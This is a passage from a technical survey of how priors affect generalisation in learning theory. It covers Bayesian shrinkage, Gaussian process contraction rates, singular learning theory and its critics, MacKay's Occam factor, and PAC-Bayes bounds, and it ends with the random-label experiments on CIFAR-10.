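When the true variance is 10, the same prior makes the estimate much worse. With 5 measurements, the Bayesian estimate shrinks every average to a third of its value, and its error is 4.47, or 22 times the sample average's error of 0.2. The matching prior, with variance 10, would only have reduced the error to 0.196. A learner who does not know the variance therefore risks far more by assuming 0.1 than by using the sample average.

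| Measurements per mean | Error of sample average | Error with prior variance 0.1, true variance 0.1 | Error with prior variance 0.1, true variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.0167 | 0.292 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.00196 | 0.00577 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0001996 | 0.000239 |

With 5,000 measurements, the bad prior still gives an error 20 per cent higher than the sample average's, while the good prior gives one only 0.2 per cent lower.

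### Smoothness as a hidden prior

So far the prior has affected the size of the error but not the rate. When the unknown is a function, the rate itself depends on what the learner assumes beforehand. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, studied functions of k inputs that have s derivatives. Under some regularity conditions, the best possible rate for the typical error is

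n^(−s/(2s + k))

This is a minimax rate, meaning the fastest rate that any learner can guarantee for every function in the class. With ten inputs and one derivative, it is n^(−1/12), so halving the error takes 4,096 times as many examples. If the function has ten derivatives instead, the rate is n^(−1/3), and halving the error takes eight times as many.

The number of derivatives is assumed before seeing the data. Stone's earlier paper, *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (1980), had made the role of this assumption explicit. In it, the true function belongs to a given class and the rate holds uniformly over that class. The choice of class again acts as a crude prior, and changing it changes the rate, so at least some convergence rates contain prior information.

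However, a minimax rate leaves out any preference for some functions in the class over others. Like the VC dimension, it stays the same if a fixed function g is added to every member, because a learner who knows g can subtract g(x) from each label. A rate also omits constant factors, such as the factor of three between the two ways of estimating means.

### Gaussian processes and the rate of learning

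A Gaussian process prior's preferences among functions within a class affect the contraction rate, which is the speed at which the posterior closes in on the true function. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008) showed in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors* that this rate depends on the prior probability of small neighbourhoods and on where the true function lies relative to the prior.

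The argument starts from the prior probability of all functions within a distance ε of the truth. Roughly, the posterior can concentrate on that neighbourhood once the information in the data, of order nε², exceeds the negative log of the neighbourhood's prior probability. In a regular model with d parameters, this probability shrinks as εᵈ, so its negative log is d log(1/ε) plus a constant, and the prior density affects only the constant.

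Under a Gaussian process, the probability falls much faster as ε shrinks. Brownian motion is a Gaussian process with continuous but very jagged paths, and the probability that a path stays within ε of zero is about e^(−c/ε²) for some constant c. Setting 1/ε² equal to nε² gives ε = n^(−1/4). More generally, if typical draws from a process on one input have smoothness a (½ for Brownian motion), the negative log probability is of order ε^(−1/a), and the same calculation gives ε = n^(−a/(2a + 1)).

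That result covers true functions at least as smooth as the prior's typical draws, which have smoothness a. If the true function has smoothness s < a, the rate slows to n^(−s/(2a + 1)), because the prior gives little probability to the neighbourhood of a function rougher than its own draws.

When the true function has one input and two derivatives, a prior whose draws also have a smoothness of two gives the rate n^(−2/5), which is Stone's optimal rate. Brownian motion with a random starting value gives n^(−1/4), and a prior with a smoothness of five gives n^(−2/11). Halving the error takes about 6 times as many examples under the matching prior, 16 times under Brownian motion and 45 times under the smoothest prior. All three priors can approximate any continuous function on an interval, so their support does not explain the difference in rates.

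This is why van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods*, recommended matching the smoothness of the prior to that of the unknown function. Their upper bounds on the error do not by themselves rule out faster learning under a poorly matched prior. Castillo (2008), in *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors*, proved corresponding lower bounds, which establish the precise rate in several settings and show that a poorly matched prior can slow it.

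The learner can correct some mismatches between the prior's smoothness and the true function's by rescaling the prior. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2007), in *Bayesian inference with rescaled Gaussian process priors*, showed that rescaling a smooth process changes its contraction rate, and that a suitable rescaling makes the rate optimal. Compressing the input axis makes the draws wigglier, which lets an overly smooth prior fit a rougher function.

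These results also cover the case of infinitely many functions. The earlier limit of log₂(1/P(f)) bits on what a poor prior can add to the total loss is typically infinite for a Gaussian process, because the process gives each individual function zero probability. *Information Consistency of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods* (2008) replaces this limit with a bound on the total log loss that depends strongly on the process's covariance function. The added loss per example can still go to zero, but how quickly depends on both the prior and the true function.

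### Singular models and the learning coefficient

A neural network has finitely many parameters but is not a regular model. Doubling the weights into a rectified linear unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, so different parameter values can give the same predictions. The likelihood then has ridges instead of a single peak, and the Fisher information matrix has zero eigenvalues. Such models are called singular, and Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to cover them.

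Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives the replacement for the regular expansion:

log P(D) = log P(D | θ₀) − λ log n + (m − 1) log log n + R′

Here θ₀ is a best possible parameter value and R′ is a bounded random term. The number λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, and m is its multiplicity. Both come from the volume of nearly optimal parameters. Let K(θ) be the expected loss in log-likelihood per example from using θ instead of θ₀. As ε shrinks, the prior probability that K(θ) is below ε is proportional to

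ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Setting ε to 1/n and taking the logarithm gives the two middle terms of the expansion. In a regular model, K is approximately quadratic, so the nearly optimal parameters fill a d-dimensional ball of radius about √ε. The ball's volume is of order ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1, as in BIC.

The simplest example of a singular model has two parameters, a and b, and predicts y = abx. Suppose the true product is zero, the inputs are scaled so that K = (ab)², and the prior makes a and b independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The parameters with K below ε form a thin cross around the two axes, and their prior probability is √ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). So λ is ½ and m is 2, whereas a regular model with two parameters has λ = 1. At 60,000 examples, the two terms give a penalty of 3.1, compared with 11.0 for the regular model.

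Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, describes an easier case in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). If K is a sum of squares of separate parameters near the best value, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of squares. With ten parameters and eight squares, λ is 4 instead of 5, because two parameters can vary without changing K.

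Under the theory's assumptions, the learning coefficient λ also determines how close Bayesian prediction comes to the best achievable log loss. Its expected loss is higher by λ/n, plus smaller terms, compared with d/(2n) for a regular model. Extra parameters therefore need not make predictions worse if λ stays low, so a poor BIC score does not show that the image classifier will predict badly. This advantage is specific to averaging over the posterior. Watanabe points out that choosing the single best-fitting parameter value in a singular model lowers the training loss but raises the expected loss on new cases.

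As in the regular case, the prior density usually affects only the bounded term. If a and b ranged between −½ and ½, the thin cross would be about four times as probable for very small ε. That would add roughly log 4 to R′ and leave λ and m unchanged.

But a prior that is zero at the singularities can change λ itself. In the same example, a prior density proportional to |ab| is zero on both axes and raises λ from ½ to 1, which doubles the learner's excess loss in the limit. Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard default derived from the Fisher information, is zero at singularities and so makes λ at least d/2 in singular models. In mixture models, which combine several distributions, λ can depend on a setting in the usual prior for the mixing proportions.

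The expansion is difficult to apply to data because λ depends on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, avoids calculating λ by averaging the log-likelihood over a weakened posterior in which each example counts for only 1/log n as much as usual. This average matches log P(D) up to terms smaller than log n. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) uses the method to choose between causal graphs. The paper requires a smooth prior, a compact parameter space and conditions on the likelihood, and calls these requirements mild.

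### Skalse's polynomial

The researcher Joar Skalse disputes that any of this explains generalisation in neural networks. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse constructs a learner that fits polynomials of degree four with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The learner sees one data point, f(1) = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and the constant function is intuitively the best guess. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because setting the longer products to zero leaves the parameters free to vary in the most directions. So a learner that satisfies the theory's assumptions can prefer the most complicated of the five solutions.

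Strictly speaking, all five functions have the same learning coefficient, λ = 5/2. When the data determine the whole polynomial, K behaves like the sum of the squared errors in its five coefficients. By Watanabe's rules for combining separate groups of parameters, each coefficient contributes ½ to λ, whether its true value is 0 or 1. The functions differ in multiplicity, which is 7 for the constant function and 11 for x⁴, so the preference for x⁴ enters through the log log n term.

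Skalse's conclusion still holds after this correction, and it can be reached without a large-n expansion. If each parameter has a uniform prior between −2 and 2, the prior probability that every coefficient is within 0.01 of those of x⁴ is about 50 times the corresponding probability for the constant function 1. A product of five random numbers is often close to zero and seldom close to 1, so the constant term is rarely near 1. Since both functions fit the one data point, the posterior favours x⁴ by about the same factor.

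Skalse argues from examples like this that a Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior over parameters and its parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter value. Skalse writes that singular learning theory "abstracts away from both the prior and the parameter-function map". This overstates the case for the learning coefficient λ, because Watanabe defines λ from K and the prior, and K depends on the parameter-function map. For the polynomial learner, the theory gives the right order of preference once multiplicity is included.

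Skalse is more convincing in arguing that the theorem does not guarantee that the learner's order of preference suits the problem. Replacing each power of x with a different one would give a learner that has the same set of learning coefficients but prefers constants. To explain why networks predict well, one must also assume that regions with low λ contain the functions that real problems require. Skalse thinks this is probably true of networks, whose parameter-function maps favour simple functions, but argues that the simplicity bias then explains generalisation without singular learning theory.

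Murfet replied in the discussion under Skalse's post that people conflate two questions. The first is how a model with so many parameters could generalise at all, given that criteria such as BIC seem to rule it out. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. Murfet thought singular learning theory came close to answering the first but was far from answering the second. Skalse agreed that this was the point at issue but found the first question less mysterious, since an ideal Bayesian would already give some probability to every computable model.

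The two-parameter example supports Murfet's distinction. It shows that a redundant parameter need not raise the leading penalty, so a high parameter count does not by itself imply poor prediction. However, the example gives no reason to expect the true product to be zero.

Murfet also objected that λ measures how hard it is to represent a distribution precisely with a given model's parameters, and was never meant to measure the intrinsic simplicity of a function. That removes the apparent contradiction in the polynomial example, but it also means that a low λ is evidence of simplicity only for models in which the two go together. They may well go together in neural networks. A wide network computing a function that a narrower one could compute has spare units, and their weights are partly free to vary, which tends to lower λ.

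### More parameters than examples

A separate dispute is over how large the sample size n must be for the expansion to be accurate. Watanabe's theorems keep the model fixed while n goes to infinity, which is the opposite of the overparameterised case. Skalse objected that generalisation with unlimited data was no mystery, because a finite VC dimension already guarantees it for binary classification. Singular learning theory adds a term, λ/n, that can be far smaller than a worst-case bound but is useful only if the expansion is accurate at realistic n.

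The theorems also assume that K is analytic, roughly meaning that a power series describes it near every point. This need not hold for networks of rectified linear units. Skalse gives the example of the loss min(|a|, |b|), which is zero on two crossing lines, like (ab)², but a random walk over low-loss parameters would not spend most of its time near the crossing. A smooth approximation to this loss is flatter at the crossing, and the extra flatness makes the walk concentrate there. Skalse does not consider the assumption a serious defect by itself, since smooth functions can approximate rectified linear units closely, but sees a problem when it is combined with unlimited data.

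Dmitry Vaintrob argues in more detail in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that for any fixed network there is a sample size beyond which the expansion holds, but that in the worst case this size is exponential in some power of the number of parameters. The singularity also has to be exact. In the two-parameter example, suppose the true product is 0.001 instead of zero. Until there are around a million examples, the two values are hard to tell apart from the data, and the calculation for zero is a good approximation. With many more examples it becomes wrong, and the log log n term disappears. In a large network, many such small departures from exact zero may matter at different sample sizes.

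Vaintrob gives two cases in which the singular expansion appears to fail. The first is a network that learns modular addition, the wrap-around arithmetic of a clock. Researchers had predicted its marginal likelihood with mean-field theory, a method from physics that treats each neuron as an independent draw from a common distribution. Experiments confirmed the prediction. The leading term is a sum of equal contributions from the neurons and does not come from the neighbourhood of any singular point.

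The other case is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. The singular expansion makes a useful prediction if the matrix has a few large components and the rest are exactly zero. In measured weight matrices, the components shrink gradually, roughly as a power law, with no gap at which to cut them off. According to Vaintrob, setting the small ones to zero gives a marginal likelihood that depends on n in the wrong way. Vaintrob only sketches this calculation, so it is weaker evidence than the modular-addition result, but the absence of a gap is a clear reason for doubt.

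Supporters of the theory reply that scientists routinely use large-n expansions well outside the range in which anyone has proved them accurate. Murfet thinks experiments have to decide where this one works, and says it has worked surprisingly well in small networks at fairly low n. Critics in a later online exchange answered that one can also compare the sizes of the terms directly. They guessed that overparameterised networks already generalise at sample sizes where the supposedly minor terms, including the prior's, are larger than the differences in λ log n.

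In the means example, with five measurements per mean, adding more means never makes the prior's contribution negligible, because the contribution grows with the number of parameters. There is a little evidence that the same happens in trained networks. Murfet told Filan that in experiments on a small model the prior's bounded term was "not insignificant" at the sample sizes used. It could favour some regions of parameter space over others throughout the range of sample sizes that experiments usually cover. Murfet also speculated that this term might explain why deep linear networks learn differently when their initial weights are very close to zero.

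Comparing the terms in larger networks requires an estimate of the learning coefficient, λ. Murfet's colleagues estimate it by sampling parameters near a trained solution. The estimates are fairly accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true value is known from theory. But deep linear networks are less degenerate than networks with nonlinear units. When the interview appeared in May 2024, nobody knew the true λ of a language model, so nobody could check the estimates against it. Murfet trusted changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute value, but a comparison with the prior's term requires the absolute value.

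## Bayesian evidence, Occam bounds and PAC-Bayes, 1987 to 2003

BIC drops the prior density, although in a model with many parameters the prior density can matter about as much as the penalty BIC keeps. From the late 1980s, two groups developed theories that kept the prior. Bayesians calculated the marginal likelihood at the sample sizes they had, and learning theorists gave each function its own share of the failure probability.

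### The Occam factor

MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) compares ways of drawing a curve through noisy points. MacKay treats models with the same parameters but different priors as different models, and ranks them by marginal likelihood.

Suppose a model has one parameter w, with a prior that is uniform over a range of width Δ₀. After the data arrive, only a narrower range of width Δ around the best value ŵ remains plausible. The marginal likelihood is then roughly the likelihood at ŵ times the fraction of the prior range that remains:

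P(D) ≈ P(D | ŵ) × Δ/Δ₀

The fraction Δ/Δ₀ is the Occam factor, named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. If it is 1/100, the model amounts to 100 submodels, of which the data rule out 99. With ten such parameters, the factors multiply to 10⁻²⁰, which only a much better fit can offset.

In the earlier example of estimating a Gaussian mean, five data points averaged 0.3 and the two priors had variances of 0.1 and 10. The posterior's standard deviation is 0.82 of the prior's under the narrow prior and 0.14 under the wide one. These width ratios alone favour the narrow prior by a factor of 5.8. The narrow prior fits an average of 0.3 slightly less well, which reduces the ratio of marginal likelihoods to the 5.0 given earlier.

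A wide prior lowers a model's evidence because the model's probabilities for all possible datasets must sum to one, so a model that could have produced almost anything gives little probability to the dataset that occurs. MacKay contrasts the complexity measured by this Occam factor with the VC dimension. The Occam factor concerns the model's predictions, so it depends on the number of data points and on the data themselves.

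MacKay tried the method on two small datasets. The first had 37 points from a spiky curve. The best of the splines (smooth piecewise curves) had a log marginal likelihood of −5.6, compared with −47 for the best polynomial and −66 for Hermite functions. The second dataset came from a Hermite function with three coefficients. The Hermite model had a log marginal likelihood of 42.2 and the runner-up 27.1, which makes the Hermite model more than three million times as probable if the two have equal prior probability. MacKay also proved that when datasets are drawn from a true model and its prior, no other fixed model has a higher expected log marginal likelihood than the true one.

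Comparing models by marginal likelihood still requires a prior over models. MacKay takes an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, the "Sure Thing" hypothesis that the data would be exactly what they turned out to be. This hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1 and has no parameters to penalise. MacKay rejects it because it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, one for each possible dataset, which should each have a tiny prior probability.

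### Effective dimension

If the data leave a parameter as uncertain as it was under the prior, its Occam factor is 1 and it costs nothing. MacKay therefore replaced the parameter count with a count of the parameters that the data determine. Let λᵢ now stand for the curvature of the negative log-likelihood in direction i, an eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives, instead of the learning coefficient. If the prior is Gaussian with variance 1/α in every direction, the effective dimension is

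d_eff = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

A direction with λᵢ much larger than α adds almost 1 to the sum, and one with λᵢ much smaller than α adds almost nothing. For quadratic losses, the prior shrinks the best-fitting value in each direction towards zero by multiplying it by that direction's term in the sum.

In the earlier example with many means, the prior variance of 0.1 gives α = 10, and five measurements of a mean give λ = 5. Each mean adds 5/(5 + 10) = 1/3 to the effective dimension, so a million means have an effective dimension of about 333,000. With 5,000 measurements per mean, the effective dimension rises to about 998,000. Nearly flat directions can still matter when there are many of them. A model with α = 1, 100 directions of curvature 1,000 and 999,900 directions of curvature 0.001 has an effective dimension of about 1,100, and the nearly flat directions supply about 1,000 of that.

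MacKay used the effective dimension to set the strength of the regulariser without a separate validation set. At the value of α that maximises the marginal likelihood, the prior variance 1/α equals the sum of the squared fitted weights divided by d_eff. In the means example, the shrunken estimates have an average square of 0.033, and dividing by a third gives the true variance of 0.1.

This procedure looks like choosing the prior after seeing the data, which is why MacKay at first objected to it. The full Bayesian calculation puts a prior on α and averages over its values. Using only the best value approximates that average well when the marginal likelihood has a sharp peak.

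The effective dimension is not a bound on the true error. Wilson points out that the curvature of the loss also depends on how the model is parameterised. For example, the rescaling of rectified linear units described earlier changes the curvatures but not the function. So a low effective dimension at one setting of the weights does not guarantee good predictions.

### Very wide networks

MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, applied the same framework to neural networks to choose between architectures and set weight penalties. The statistician Radford Neal (not the Neal cited earlier on the bias-variance trade-off) doubted that anyone should limit a network's size. He argued that a small network is an implausible model from the start, because the function one needs is rarely a sum of, say, three hidden units.

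Neal first published the supporting argument in 1994, and a later talk by Neal (2022), *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, gives a short version. Take a network with one hidden layer of H units,

f(x) = b + Σ vⱼhⱼ(x)

where hⱼ(x) is the output of unit j, and give all the weights independent Gaussian priors with mean zero. At a fixed input x, the H terms of the sum are independent and have the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, their sum becomes Gaussian as H grows, provided each term has finite variance. If the prior standard deviation of each vⱼ is ω/√H, the variance of the sum is the same at every width. The argument also works for the outputs at several inputs jointly, so the prior over functions tends to a Gaussian process with covariance

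K(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω² E[h(x)h(x′)]

where σ_b² is the prior variance of b and the average is over the weights into one hidden unit.

As H increases, the hypothesis class grows, and any bound that depends on its size gets worse. The prior over functions, however, converges to a limit, so a very wide network and an extremely wide one make nearly the same predictions. This requires the standard deviation of vⱼ to shrink as H grows. If it stayed fixed, a network with 10,000 hidden units would have outputs 100 times as large as those of a network with one.

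The choice of hidden unit determines which functions the limiting prior favours. Smooth units give smooth functions, while units that switch abruptly between two values give functions as jagged as Brownian motion. *Computing with infinite networks* gives explicit formulas for the covariance, which let a learner predict using matrix algebra, without building a network. Later work extended the limit to networks with several hidden layers.

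Neal also described a drawback of the Gaussian limit. Each output weight shrinks to zero as the network widens, so no single hidden unit has much effect or can represent a useful feature of the data by itself. Neal proposed priors with heavier tails, such as a Cauchy distribution with scale proportional to 1/H, under which a few units keep large effects. These priors are much harder to analyse. The argument also concerns learners that average over the posterior, and Neal expected that fitting a wide network by maximum likelihood would overfit badly.

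Bayesians now had conflicting advice, to choose a model's size by its marginal likelihood or to make the model as large as possible. In *Occam's Razor*, Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2001) reconciled the two with a small experiment, fitting sums of sines and cosines to 24 noisy points from a step function. A model of order D included frequencies up to D, so it had 2D + 1 coefficients.

When every coefficient had the same prior variance, the marginal likelihood peaked at about order 6 and fell for larger models. Under this prior, each added frequency makes typical draws more jagged. When the prior variance at frequency d was proportional to 1/d³, the marginal likelihood and the predictions stopped changing once the model had enough frequencies. Draws from this scaled prior approach a fixed type of fairly smooth function as frequencies are added, so extra terms hardly alter the model's predictions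 for any dataset. MacKay had likewise found in 1992 that adding more smooth, bump-shaped basis functions brought no further penalty.

Rasmussen and Ghahramani then fixed the order at 200, giving 401 coefficients for 24 points, and varied the exponent. The marginal likelihood peaked at an exponent of about 3 and was lower for both rougher and smoother priors, so it still penalised complexity. Since all these models have the same hypothesis class, what it penalised was the complexity of the functions the prior favours.

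### The Occam bound

The marginal likelihood ranks models, but it does not by itself bound the error on new data. MacKay acknowledged that it can disagree with the test error when every model under comparison has a poor prior. Learning theorists returned to the union bound to guarantee a limit on that error. In 1987, Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved that a learner will predict well if it can find a sufficiently short description of its training labels, and the general version of this result can be proved in a few lines.

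Start with a countable class and a prior P(h) over its functions. For a single function, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Instead of dividing the failure probability δ equally, give function h the share δP(h). Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives

gap(h) ≤ √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

The shares add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every function in the class at once.

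A code is a convenient way to define the prior. If no codeword is the beginning of another, each function with an ℓ-bit codeword can be given the prior 2^(−ℓ), and these priors sum to at most 1. With 60,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, a function coded in 1,000 bits has a log(1/P(h)) of 693 and a bound of √(696/120,000), or 0.076. A network with a million 32-bit weights has a code of 32 million bits and a bound of 13.6, which is vacuous. Both functions can belong to the same class, and any bound based on the VC dimension would then be the same for both.

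The bound reaches 1 at about 173,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per training example. A function that stores 60,000 random binary labels needs about 60,000 bits, which gives a bound of 0.59. Guessing has an error rate of 0.5, so the bound does not guarantee that memorising the labels does any better than guessing.

The Occam bound holds even if the prior is wrong, although a bad prior makes it loose. Its derivation assumes only that the examples are drawn independently from one source, and that the shares sum to at most one and do not depend on the training data. Wilson adds that the prior need not even be the one the learner used. In the eight-input example, by contrast, the Bayesian confidence of 94 per cent in the fifth label was justified only if the prior was justified.

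The guarantee holds for any prior, but the prior determines how often the bound is small on real problems. The theorem does not ensure that the bound will be small. Suppose a code gives short codewords to functions close to a meaningless labelling g. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ functions can have codewords of up to 1,000 bits, so if the labels are random, the chance that any of these functions fits all 60,000 labels is below 2⁻⁵⁸⁹⁹⁹. A learner using this code will almost never find a short codeword that fits the data unless the data resemble g.

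Langford (2005), in a tutorial on such bounds, proves that improving the Occam bound requires further information. One example is the number of functions that fit the data about equally well.

### McAllester's theorem

The Occam bound is useless for a continuous prior on weights, because such a prior gives each exact setting a probability of zero. David McAllester removed this limitation in work that began in 1998 and built on a 1997 paper by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1999) offered the results as an alternative to the VC dimension for models with continuous parameters. The term "PAC-Bayesian" combines Bayesian priors with PAC, or "probably approximately correct", a type of guarantee that holds for any source of data.

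The theorem concerns a learner that outputs a distribution Q over functions and draws a new function from Q for each prediction. In the form given by McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, it requires a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

true error(Q) ≤ training error(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) + log n + 2) / (2n − 1))

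The errors are averages over functions drawn from Q. The prior P is any distribution fixed before the data, and Q can depend on the data in any way, so it need not come from Bayes' rule. The term log(1/δ) is the price of confidence, and log n + 2 is left over from the proof. At 60,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, these terms come to 16 and contribute little. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

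KL(Q‖P) = average under Q of log(Q(h)/P(h))

which is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on functions to which P gave little weight.

If Q puts all its weight on one function, the divergence is log(1/P(h)) and the theorem nearly reproduces the Occam bound. Spreading Q out reduces the divergence. Suppose 2⁹⁰⁰ functions, each with a 1,000-bit codeword, have similar training errors, and Q is uniform over them. Together they have a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the divergence is 100 bits instead of 1,000, and the bound on the gap falls from 0.076 to 0.027.

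For a continuous parameter, let P be uniform over a range of width Δ₀ and Q uniform over a smaller range of width Δ inside it. The divergence is then log(Δ₀/Δ), which is minus the log of MacKay's Occam factor. Hinton and van Camp had reached a similar quantity through description length in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). They argued that networks generalise when their weights contain much less information than the training outputs. To limit that information, they added Gaussian noise to the weights, and they adjusted the noise during training to balance the information against the error.

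The proof replaces the union bound with an average over the prior. Let G(h) be the absolute gap between the training and true error of h. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for any fixed h, the average of e^((2n−1)G(h)²) over training samples is at most 4n. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the average over both samples and functions drawn from P is also at most 4n. A positive quantity exceeds its average by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample therefore satisfies

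E_P[e^((2n−1)G(h)²)] ≤ 4n/δ

The next step moves from P to Q. For any function φ of h,

E_Q[φ(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[e^(φ(h))]

This holds because the KL divergence from Q to the distribution proportional to P(h)e^(φ(h)) cannot be negative. Setting φ(h) = (2n − 1)G(h)² bounds the average of G² under Q by (KL(Q‖P) + log(4n/δ))/(2n − 1). The square of an average is no larger than the average of the squares, so taking the square root gives the theorem, with log 4 rounded up to 2. The result holds for every Q at once because the only randomness is in the sample, which is drawn before anyone chooses Q.

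McAllester also showed that, for a finite class, the Q that minimises the bound is a Gibbs distribution, which weights each function by P(h)e^(−β × training error) and so resembles a Bayesian posterior. The best β depends on the data. If the divergence at the optimum is 1,000 and there are 60,000 examples, β is about 22,000, and each extra training mistake multiplies a function's weight by 0.69.

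The guarantee covers the average error of functions drawn from Q, so an individual function could do worse. A majority vote weighted by Q has at most twice that average error, because whenever the vote is wrong, functions with at least half of Q's weight are wrong too. Voting usually does better than a random draw in practice, but in 2003 McAllester still regarded finding a better guarantee for it as an open problem.

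### The marginal likelihood in the bound

The theorem connects to the marginal likelihood most directly when labels have no noise. Let Q be the prior restricted to the functions that fit every training label and rescaled to sum to one, which is the Bayesian posterior in this case. Its training error is zero. Its divergence from the prior is the log of one over the total prior weight of the functions that fit, and that total is the marginal likelihood P(D) of the labels. So

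true error(Q) ≤ √((log(1/P(D)) + log(1/δ) + log n + 2) / (2n − 1))

Under a uniform prior over all labellings, 60,000 binary labels have a marginal likelihood of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the bound is again 0.59. If another prior gives the same labels a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ (0.1 bits per label), the bound is 0.19. McAllester's 1998 theorem for functions with zero training error has no square root and gives about 0.07 for the second prior. Valle-Pérez and Louis later built their bound for neural networks on that theorem.

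With noisy labels, the connection runs through the log loss. Wilson credits this link to Germain and colleagues (2016). Write L(Q) for the average of −log P(D | h) under Q. Then

L(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = −log P(D) + KL(Q‖posterior)

The left-hand side adds the training loss to the divergence of Q from the prior, as some PAC-Bayes bounds do. The right-hand side reaches its minimum, −log P(D), when Q is the Bayesian posterior. The model with the highest marginal likelihood therefore gets the best guarantee from those PAC-Bayes bounds. McAllester's theorem does not cover this case directly because the log loss is unbounded, so the argument needs extra assumptions about the loss.

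A better bound need not mean a lower true error. After 5,000 examples, the two priors for a single Gaussian mean lead to almost identical predictions but still differ in marginal likelihood. MacKay gave a similar reason for expecting marginal likelihood to agree imperfectly with test error. Two models may fit the same curve, but the one that allowed more possibilities beforehand has the lower marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood therefore partly reflects how improbable the data were under the prior, which no longer matters for prediction once the learner has seen them.

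### Why the bounds seemed useless for large networks

A trained network has one exact setting of its weights, so under a continuous prior its divergence is infinite. To apply the theorem, one has to blur the weights with noise. More noise lowers the divergence but tends to raise the training error. If the prior on each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and Q centres weight i on wᵢ with standard deviation sᵢ, the divergence is

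KL(Q‖P) = Σ ½(wᵢ²/σ² + sᵢ²/σ² − 1 − log(sᵢ²/σ²))

The first part is the usual squared-weight penalty, and the rest measures how precisely Q specifies each weight.

For a network with a million weights, each typically one prior standard deviation (σ) from zero, the first part of the divergence alone is 500,000, and with 60,000 examples the bound exceeds 2. If the network tolerates noise of only a tenth of σ, the full divergence is 2.3 million and the bound is 4.4. At that noise level, the bound becomes vacuous at about 52,000 weights.

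MacKay's effective dimension suggested a way to tighten the bound. If only 10,000 of the million weights needed this precision and the others could keep their prior distribution without harm, the bound on the gap would be 0.44, which is still weak but no longer vacuous. The theorem does not establish whether a real network can tolerate so much noise in most of its weights, so this has to be tested empirically.

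A bound based on a distribution over weights is also looser than necessary because it counts differences in weights that do not affect the function. Reordering a layer of 1,000 hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, and there are 1,000! such orderings. Concentrating the distribution Q around one ordering instead of spreading it over all of them increases the divergence by up to log(1,000!), or 5,912, without changing the predictions. With 60,000 examples, a divergence of that size alone gives a bound of 0.22. For this reason, Valle-Pérez and Louis argue that bounds should use the prior over functions instead of weights.

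The early applications were correspondingly small. Wilson and Izmailov cite a 2002 bound by John Langford and Rich Caruana that improved on existing ones for a network with only two hidden units. Langford reported practical results for support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, and for some neural networks. Matthias Seeger, Langford and Olivier Catoni sharpened the theorem, which helped most when the training error was low, but their versions still gave no useful bound when the divergence was in the millions. Nobody obtained a non-vacuous bound for an overparameterised network until 2017.

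Wilson and Izmailov also object to using the size of the bound to choose priors. A compact prior, which concentrates on a small region, can give a tighter bound than the prior that predicts best. They prefer priors with wide support, even when these give a weaker guarantee.

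## Random labels and the limits of uniform convergence, 2016 to 2025

In 2016, PAC-Bayes bounds were still vacuous for large networks, and researchers usually explained why such networks generalise by the size of the hypothesis class and the regularisers. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested both explanations in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training networks on random labels. The image classifier described at the start comes from their experiments.

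### Fitting random labels

The main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories. The team trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, both convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across an image. They also trained two plain networks with hidden layers of 512 units, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Then they replaced each training label with a random one and trained the networks again with the same learning rate and schedule.

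| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, with regularisers | Test accuracy, without | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
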